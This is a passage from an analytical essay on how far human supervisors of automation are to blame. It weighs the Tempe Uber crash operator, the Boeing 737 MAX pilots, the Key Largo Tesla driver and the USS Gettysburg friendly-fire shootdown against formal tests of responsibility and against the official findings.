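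Supervising a car may add up to a second to a driver's response, but adding the full second in the Tempe case is probably too pessimistic. Doing so might bring an attentive operator's response time to the 3 seconds that would reverse the Tempe verdict. Some of the delay in the simulator arose because supervising drivers waited, while people driving manually often acted before a pedestrian had become a danger. Herzberg was already walking across the road. The operator's own response time that night, about 1.7 seconds, also already includes any delay caused by supervising.

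In other ways, the Leeds study was too easy to show what happens on a long, dull trip, because its drives were short and full of hazards. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study by Greenlee and colleagues that lasted 40 minutes, almost exactly as long as the Tempe trip. Participants pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard. Overall, they did about as well with Level 2 automation as when driving manually, but their performance declined more during the automated drive. They became worse at telling hazards from harmless events.

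Physical contact with the car may help. Lee and colleagues also cite a study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers who kept their hands on the wheel responded faster to silent failures, which come without any alert. ATG told its operators to hover their hands just above the wheel.

The people in these studies were at least supposed to be looking at the road. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper about vibrating alerts, summarizes earlier work by Merat and colleagues, which found that drivers were worse at taking over from automation when they had a secondary task than when they were paying attention to the road. Their attention also drifted from the road as the level of automation rose, so some inattention arises even without a phone. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) notes that attentiveness varies greatly between individuals, so an average from any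 of these experiments is only a rough guide to what one trained operator could do.

### What the NTSB meant by complacency

The NTSB described the operator's 26.5-second look down on the first lap as "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction," although in the same analysis it called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which can seem to suggest that she could not help it.

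The two statements are compatible because neither definition of complacency the agency cites requires the inattention to be involuntary. In a footnote, the agency describes automation complacency as insufficient attention to an automated system, typically because the system rarely fails. It also quotes a NASA report that defines complacency as "self-satisfaction" based on an unjustified assumption that the system is working properly. Complacency of this kind may lead someone who has watched a car drive itself safely many times to decide that a few minutes of television are harmless.

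The timing also counts against an involuntary lapse. The show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The cabin video appears to show the operator looking at and handling something low in the console several times before then. She had not yet begun watching traffic, so a vigilance decrement could not have caused this, though complacency built up over earlier trips could have.

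If she was only listening to the show, as her lawyers say, starting it was a much less serious choice. That would not explain why she looked down, and reading messages is also voluntary. In either case, she differs from an operator who keeps her eyes on the road but fails to notice a person in it.

### The chance of missing a hazard

Both the know-how test and Kacianka and Pretschner's model treat the ability to prevent a crash as all or nothing. A more realistic measure is the operator's highest probability of preventing the crash under any plan available to her. That probability depends on whether she looks at the road in time and whether she then notices the danger.

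The first part can be estimated from her glances. If she needed 1.5 seconds to brake after looking up, and the brakes had to come on about 1.1 seconds before impact, she had to look up at least 2.6 seconds before impact. Herzberg came within a driver's normal scan 3.9 seconds before impact, which left 1.3 seconds in which she could have looked up and still braked in time.

A glance down causes a miss only if it covers the whole window. If the glance lasts L seconds and the window lasts w seconds, the window can begin at any time in the first L − w seconds of the glance. The chance of missing a hazard that arrives at random during a period of T seconds is therefore:

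m = Σ max(Lᵢ − w, 0) / T

In the roughly 180 seconds before the crash, the operator made seven glances away from the road that each lasted at least 3 seconds. During those glances, there were at least 7 × (3 − 1.3) = 11.9 seconds when a 1.3-second window could have begun and she would have missed all of it. That is 11.9 of 180 seconds, so her chance of missing the whole window was at least 6.6 percent, or about one hazard in 15.

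The true figure is probably higher. The calculation treats all seven glances as 3 seconds long, although one lasted 6.9 seconds, and it ignores her 16 shorter glances. If she looked down for 34 percent of those three minutes, as she did over the whole trip, the chance would be at least 17 percent.

The estimate could be too high because it assumes hazards are equally likely at every moment, while a careful operator looks down when the road seems safest. Using a period that ends with the crash also introduces some hindsight bias. If the fatal glance was one of the seven, leaving it out lowers the minimum to 5.9 percent.

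An operator who looks down 21 times for 1 second each spends 21 seconds looking down, the same as one who looks down seven times for 3 seconds each.

| Time from looking up to braking | Window for looking up | Chance of a miss, seven 3-second glances | Chance of a miss, 21 one-second glances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.8 seconds | 4.7% | 0% |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.3 | 6.6% | 0% |
| 2 seconds | 0.8 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
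| 2.5 seconds | 0.3 | 10.5% | 8.2% |

Short glances away from the road are much safer than long ones, but they lose most of that advantage if the operator needs 2.5 seconds to respond, because she then has to be looking at the road almost exactly when the hazard appears.

The zeros in the table are correct only if any look at the road is enough, but people sometimes look straight at a hazard without noticing it. Let d be the chance that an operator who looks up in time also notices the person and brakes. Her overall chance of preventing the collision is then d × (1 − m).

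No experiment has measured d for Tempe, so these numbers are invented. If d is 90 percent, an operator who takes only short glances prevents 90 percent of such collisions, while one who takes the actual operator's long glances prevents at most 84 percent. If boredom has lowered d to 50 percent, the figures are 50 percent and at most 47 percent. The vigilance decrement therefore reduces the difference her glances made, but removes it only if a bored operator never notices anything.

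On the night of the crash, her final glance away from the road lasted the whole window, so she had no chance of preventing the collision. If she had been watching, the chance would have been d. Since d is less than 100 percent, a strict know-how test would excuse her. The earlier finding that she knew how to prevent the crash must therefore mean that she had a plan that would probably have worked.

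### Tracing her ignorance to an earlier choice

Ignorance is normally an excuse, but philosophers sometimes answer it with a tracing argument, which follows a person's ignorance back to an earlier choice for which she was to blame. Applied to Tempe, the argument has six premises:

1. In the last seconds when braking would have worked, the operator did not know that Herzberg was in the road.
2. She did not know because she was looking down.
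3. She could have avoided looking down for so long.
4. She knew, or should have known, that a long look down could make her miss someone.
5. She had no good enough reason to take that risk.
6. A person is to blame for failing to act out of ignorance if she caused the ignorance by an avoidable and unjustified choice whose danger she could foresee.

It follows that she is to blame for not braking in time.

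The first premise is secure. The second is probably true, but if d was low, she might not have noticed Herzberg even with her eyes on the road. The fourth is also strong, given her training and her experience with jaywalkers. The fifth depends partly on what she was looking at. Reading her employer's messages would be a better reason to look away than watching a talent show, but still a poor reason to do so for 5 seconds at 45 mph.

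The third premise is harder to judge because the answer depends on which choice we trace her ignorance to. Someone who looks down 23 times in three minutes may be acting largely from habit. Putting a phone within view before the drive was more deliberate, since she was parked and had plenty of time to think. But that choice was further removed from the death, and she could still have ignored the phone once she was driving. The argument is strongest if it relies on the whole pattern of setting up a distraction and then repeatedly returning to it.

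The sixth premise is a moral principle rather than a fact about the crash. Devitt (2022), writing about people who work with AI in military teams, similarly holds that an uninformed person is not blameworthy unless her own actions prevented her from being relevantly informed. This rule is weaker than the sixth premise because it allows blame when someone has kept herself uninformed but does not require it. Someone who looks away to help a choking passenger has also kept herself uninformed, but few people would blame her. The fourth and fifth premises are meant to exclude such cases.

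The argument does not apply to an operator who watches the road but fails to notice Herzberg, because that operator made no earlier choice to be ignorant. An operator who knew she was too tired to drive may be an exception. A month before the crash, ATG had reminded supervisors that operators who felt fatigued should go home if necessary, without being disciplined. Otherwise, the blame for an unavoidable lapse belongs with whoever designed a job that required operators never to lapse.

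### Whether a foreseeable lapse excuses the operator

The obvious objection is that ATG should have expected something like this. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the human and the car as one system. Its failure rate on the road includes the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the fraction of those failures that the supervisor doesn't correct. They add that supervision becomes harder as the automation improves. A company therefore cannot assume that an operator who coped with an early version of the software will cope as well with a better one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that a human driver's chance of success also depends on which failures the automation produces.

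A company can foresee the danger more easily than an employee can, as an invented example shows. Suppose the ADS mishandled a crossing pedestrian once in 5,000 trips, and its operators missed 6.6 percent of those pedestrians. Over 50,000 trips, about the number ATG's cars had made on this route, the company should expect 0.66 collisions. An operator who had driven the route 73 times would have had only about one chance in 1,000 of being involved in a collision, so she could reasonably think it was unlikely to happen to her.

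Koopman and Osyk want a developer to show that its supervisors stay alert and handle failures adequately, and that the failures are of a kind people can supervise. Their paper appeared a year after the crash, so it would be unfair to fault ATG for not following it, but the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues was already 25 years old at the time of the crash. An expert quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) concludes that cars should either depend less on the driver or monitor her engagement in real time.

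Devitt warns of "cooked apples", good people whom an organization puts in situations where they can hardly make good decisions. If the operator was one of them, blaming her would be misplaced. Working alone in a car that almost never needed help is such a situation, and receiving a stream of messages from headquarters would be another.

The best reply is that the company is more responsible if it could have foreseen the operator's lapse, but the operator is still responsible too. Similarly, a thief is still to blame for stealing from a bank that left its vault open, even though the bank could have expected a theft.

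This reply works only if the lapse was foreseeable because many people would choose it. If it was foreseeable because hardly anyone could avoid it, the operator has a real excuse. The experiments suggest that hardly anyone could avoid some failures to notice a hazard, but they give much less reason to think that a person 45 minutes into a drive cannot avoid repeatedly looking down for 3 seconds or more.

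The best evidence would have been how her colleagues behaved, which ATG's cabin recordings could have shown. If most lone operators were soon spending a third of their time looking down, then keeping watch was probably much harder than ATG's rules implied, and she deserves less blame than she would if most of them rarely looked away.

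## Four other accidents put to the same tests

The Tempe operator could have learned of the danger by looking up, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had a misleading symbol on their screen and little time to question it. Supervisors can also lack knowledge because a manufacturer never told them about its software, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, or because a colleague did not pass on what they knew, as when the USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet. A Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida, resembles the Tempe crash more closely, except that a jury divided the fault between the driver and the company.

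The verdicts here are original too, and they rest on much coarser models than the one for Tempe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019. Both planes had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. In both crashes, MCAS relied on a single sensor, and that sensor failed (Eze, 2022, *NTSB Issues Official Critique of Boeing 737 MAX 2019 Crash Report*).

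MCAS changed the trim, the angle of the horizontal tail. Pilots normally adjust the trim with electric switches on their control columns. They also had two cutout switches that disconnected the electric motor, and could then adjust the trim by turning a wheel by hand.

The Lion Air pilots could feel the nose dropping and see the trim wheel turning. But Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed, and it stopped whenever they trimmed the nose back up, then started again a few seconds later, instead of running continuously as a runaway motor would. They countered it more than 20 times without using the cutout switches.

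Using those switches at any time in the minutes before the final dive would probably have saved them. The same plane had similar problems on its previous flight, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The crew on that flight, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, didn't know about MCAS either, but they cut out the electric trim and landed safely. "Cut out the trim if the nose keeps dropping" was therefore a uniform strategy, since a pilot could follow it without knowing why the nose was dropping.

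It is harder to say whether the pilots of Flight 610 knew that this plan would work. The definitions of responsibility assume that players know the rules of the game, but Boeing had not told the pilots about MCAS. An investigator can represent their ignorance by adding a possible world without MCAS, in which something else is pushing the nose down and the pilots still need their electric trim. If the model includes that world, no plan was sure to work, so the pilots are not responsible under the know-how test. They are responsible if the investigator excludes that world on the grounds that a trained pilot should recognize a trim fault whatever its cause.

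Boeing had assumed something like the stricter view, that pilots would treat an MCAS failure as an ordinary trim fault and use the existing procedure. That was a lot to expect during a flight with several conflicting warnings. It seems fairer to include the extra world, because the pilots could not rule it out without a description of the software.

Indonesian investigators blamed the crash on a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, rather than on the pilots alone (Euronews, 2019). They also found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. Boeing knew about MCAS and the switches that would stop it, so it satisfies Naumov and Tao's formula for the duty to warn. Boeing could also have connected MCAS to both of the plane's sensors so that the software could detect when they disagreed.

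The second missed warning came after the previous flight. KNKT found that the crew's entry in the defect record was incomplete and that nobody fixed the fault. That crew had just learned what the problem looked like and how to survive it. Between them, the two crews had the knowledge and the controls to prevent the crash, and the first crew could have passed on what it knew through the defect record. It had hours to do so, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to get information from anyone else.

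The Ethiopian pilots were in a different position, because Boeing had by then sent airlines a notice with the procedure to follow if MCAS activated by mistake. They used the cutout switches, but the nose was still trimmed down, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. They apparently turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

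The pilots' deadline therefore depended on speed as well as time. Early in the flight, they could have reduced thrust, brought the nose back up with the electric switches and then cut out the motor, which would have worked whether or not MCAS was about to activate again. Once the plane was going very fast, these steps were harder, and cutting out the motor before bringing the nose up left them with a trim wheel they could hardly move.

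Investigators disagreed about how far to blame the crew. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) concluded that MCAS had made the plane unrecoverable. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB disputed that MCAS alone had done so and argued that the crew's response, their management of thrust and the airline's training were critical factors. The EAIB left the NTSB's comments out of its final report, so the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). In January 2023, it published further comments on several of the EAIB's findings.

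The NTSB's criticism of the pilots calls for some caution, because the NTSB represents the country where Boeing designs and builds its planes. But France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, made a similar complaint, and France is home to Boeing's main rival, Airbus. BEA (2023) accepted the EAIB's conclusions about MCAS but called for more analysis of how the crew performed between the sensor's failure and MCAS's activation.

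These positions conflict less if they concern different moments. Near the end, the crew may have had no plan they could rely on. A few minutes earlier they had one, which is enough for strategic backward responsibility if they knew it would work. The verdict depends on whether they knew, before the plane was going too fast, that speed would make the wheel unusable. If neither the notice nor their training had taught them this, they had instructions without the know-how to make them work. The NTSB's own criticism of the airline's training makes it more plausible that they lacked this know-how.

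### The Key Largo crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

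McGee could not see the couple while he was bending down, but he knew he wasn't watching the road. He also had less need than the Tempe operator to know whether anyone was ahead, because his road ended at a T-intersection and he had to slow down whether or not anyone was parked on the far side.

A car braking at 0.92 g, as the Tempe test car did, needs about 140 feet to stop from 62 mph. McGee would have had to brake at least 1.5 seconds before the impact. If he needed 2 seconds to respond, he had to look up about 3.5 seconds before it, when he was about 320 feet away. It would have been easier to leave the phone on the floor until he had stopped.

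In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent at fault and Tesla 33 percent. Hoodline's *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up in 243 million Autopilot crash* (2026) puts total compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla owed only its own share, which Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

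Tesla says it should pay less even if the verdict stands. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla calculates the limit from its own share of the compensatory damages, for a total of $172 million, while the plaintiffs calculate it from the full $129 million. On the plaintiffs' reading, the limit is $387 million and doesn't reduce the award.

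Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The case was still pending before the federal appeals court in early August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked the court in July to throw out the verdict, arguing that carmakers should have no duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

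McGee is responsible on any of the tests. Before he reached for the phone, he had a plan available that was sure to work in every situation he had reason to consider and required only a short wait. This verdict is firmer than the one on the Tempe operator, because that one depends on how quickly the operator would have noticed a pedestrian in the dark.

The verdict on Tesla is less certain. The company already knew of the idea of alerting disengaged drivers, because it was one of the six manufacturers that received the NTSB's 2017 recommendation about them. But an alert would have had to sound about 3.5 seconds before the impact, and whether it could have depends on how long McGee had been looking down. Tesla also argued that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, so the car's own braking may not have been available as a backup.

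Tesla could instead have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads with intersections like this one. That might have saved Benavides, since a driver who has to steer is less likely to hunt for a phone, but people reach for phones in ordinary cars too. Tesla therefore had several ways to make the death less likely, but perhaps no sure way to prevent it while still selling Autopilot. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, Tesla would still have a substantial degree of blameworthiness.

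The tests support the jury's decision to blame both parties, but they don't produce the figure of 67 percent. The Shapley value would give each party half if either alone could have prevented the crash, but the jury was judging how badly each had behaved.

We should be careful about applying the same split to Tempe, because McGee was a private owner using a product, while the Tempe operator was a trained employee whose job was to watch an experimental car. Her training counts against her, but her employer also controlled her working conditions far more closely than Tesla controlled the conditions in which McGee drove.

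### The USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

Early on December 22, 2024, local time (late on December 21 GMT), the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets in the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* after an operation against the Houthi rebels in Yemen. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other missed.

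The cruiser's team thought the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. This fear was reasonable because the Houthis had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the strike group (the carrier and its escorts) that night. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had much less evidence that anyone was firing anti-radiation missiles at them.

The Gettysburg's displays showed the jets as "unknown" rather than friendly. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had taken over while the jets were returning, and that the new operators didn't know the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the radio network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been out for about three hours that evening. Observers on the ship also believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

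TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, until shortly before the launches, and that a radar plane overhead was having problems with its radar. Still, Navy investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly.

The cruiser's team had better ways to check than the Patriot crew:

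| Check | Patriot crew, Tornado | Gettysburg's team |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not reply | The ship's own equipment was faulty, and it had failed several times before |
| Data link | Equipment still on its way from the United States | Installed, but unreliable |
| Voice | Relay through a neighboring battery | Circuits shared with the strike group |
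| Which aircraft were still flying | No direct way to find out | Could presumably have asked the carrier |

The faulty IFF on the Gettysburg also meant that a missing reply was almost no evidence of a missile. The operators could not recognize this because they thought the system was working. For the Patriot crew, whose equipment was working, a missing reply was at least weak evidence.

Investigators described this as a "false belief", and a logic of knowledge handles false beliefs badly. Because nobody can know something untrue, the logic always includes the real state among those an agent considers possible. A model of the Gettysburg therefore has to include a broken IFF among the states the operators considered possible, even though they had not thought of it, which makes them look more open-minded than they were. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's probabilities fit better because an operator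 can give a broken IFF a very low probability, and we can ask whether that was reasonable.

The two launches came within about a minute of each other. Somebody on the team could have asked the carrier whether any jets were still out before the ship fired the first missile, and could have ordered the ship to cease fire before it launched the second. Air Force Times reports that a military lawyer with the strike group noticed signs of friendly aircraft at 11:25 p.m., and that a voice then came over a circuit saying, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had already been launched for most of that time, so an order could have protected the second jet only if it had come within the first minute or so.

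The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, was much harder on the cruiser's captain than Central Command had been on the Patriot crews. Investigators concluded that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they also found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasizes poor cohesion and a lack of joint training. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

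It is unclear what happened to the people involved. The captain, Justin Hodges, left his post in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him. The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted report does not establish whether he was fired. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" but did not feel obliged to publish them. Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes the official as saying that these could range from removing a sailor's watch qualification to administrative measures under military law.

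Holding fire would have spared both jets, so if the harm is only the loss of a friendly aircraft, the captain knew how to prevent it. If the harm also includes a cruise missile hitting a ship, he had no plan of his own that was sure to work. The same was true of the Tornado crew. Unlike that crew, he could have reduced the danger to the jets by asking one more question, perhaps with little added risk to his ship. He had also been told earlier that strike jets were taking on air-defense duties, and was surprised enough to call his superiors. That should have made him more skeptical that every friendly aircraft had landed.

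The strike group as a whole knew how to prevent the shootdown. Investigators found that its watchstanders "possessed sufficient information and the time required" to do so. This is close to a finding of distributed knowledge, but more useful than the formal definition because it includes whether there was time to act. A working circuit was not enough, because calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

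As with Lion Air, some of the missing knowledge was not passed on at a handover. Several operators told investigators that the IFF often failed, but the ship's crew did not properly report the failures up the chain of command. Telling the new watch not to rely on the IFF would have taken a few seconds. Ignorance excuses the captain less than it excuses the operators who had just sat down, because investigators thought he had been in a position to understand the faults and do something about them.

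### Comparing the tests with the official findings

| Supervisor | Main official finding | Did they know how to prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air pilots | Design, training and maintenance failures | No, if they could not rule out causes other than a trim fault |
| Ethiopian pilots | EAIB: MCAS made the plane unrecoverable. NTSB: crew response also mattered | Only if they knew early enough that speed would make the wheel unusable |
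| Key Largo driver | 67 percent at fault | Yes |
| Gettysburg's captain | Decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" | Yes, if the harm is only the loss of a jet. Otherwise only together with the strike group |

The tests help most with the Ethiopian crash, where the official bodies disagreed. An investigator who has to name a moment and a plan can see that the EAIB and the BEA were partly concerned with different parts of the flight. The tests also give a clear reason to treat the Lion Air pilots more leniently than the Key Largo driver, although the official findings already support this.

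The tests are worse than the official findings at separating the Gettysburg's captain from the Tornado's Patriot crew. The strict know-how test gives the same answer for both, whichever formula we use, even though the captain had several practical ways to check the target and the crew had very few. Investigators noticed this difference without any formal logic. A measure based on probability and cost would also reflect it, but would need numbers that nobody recorded at the time.

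The obstacles to building fuller models also differ. For the 737 MAX crashes, flight data is plentiful, but it is difficult to decide what a trained pilot should have known. For Key Largo, the most useful evidence is the data that experts recovered from the car's Autopilot computer and presented to the jury. This data could help establish how long McGee had to respond.

The Gettysburg record is the thinnest of the three, because the Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions. Accounts of the second missile conflict. AP reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, while the jet's crew said its motor burned out before it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. If the ship did stop it, the team could perhaps have aborted the first missile as well. The published times are too imprecise to show whether the call to stop shooting came before the second launch. If the captain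 heard the call before that launch, he knew he was firing at his own side, and holding fire was safe on any definition of the harm.
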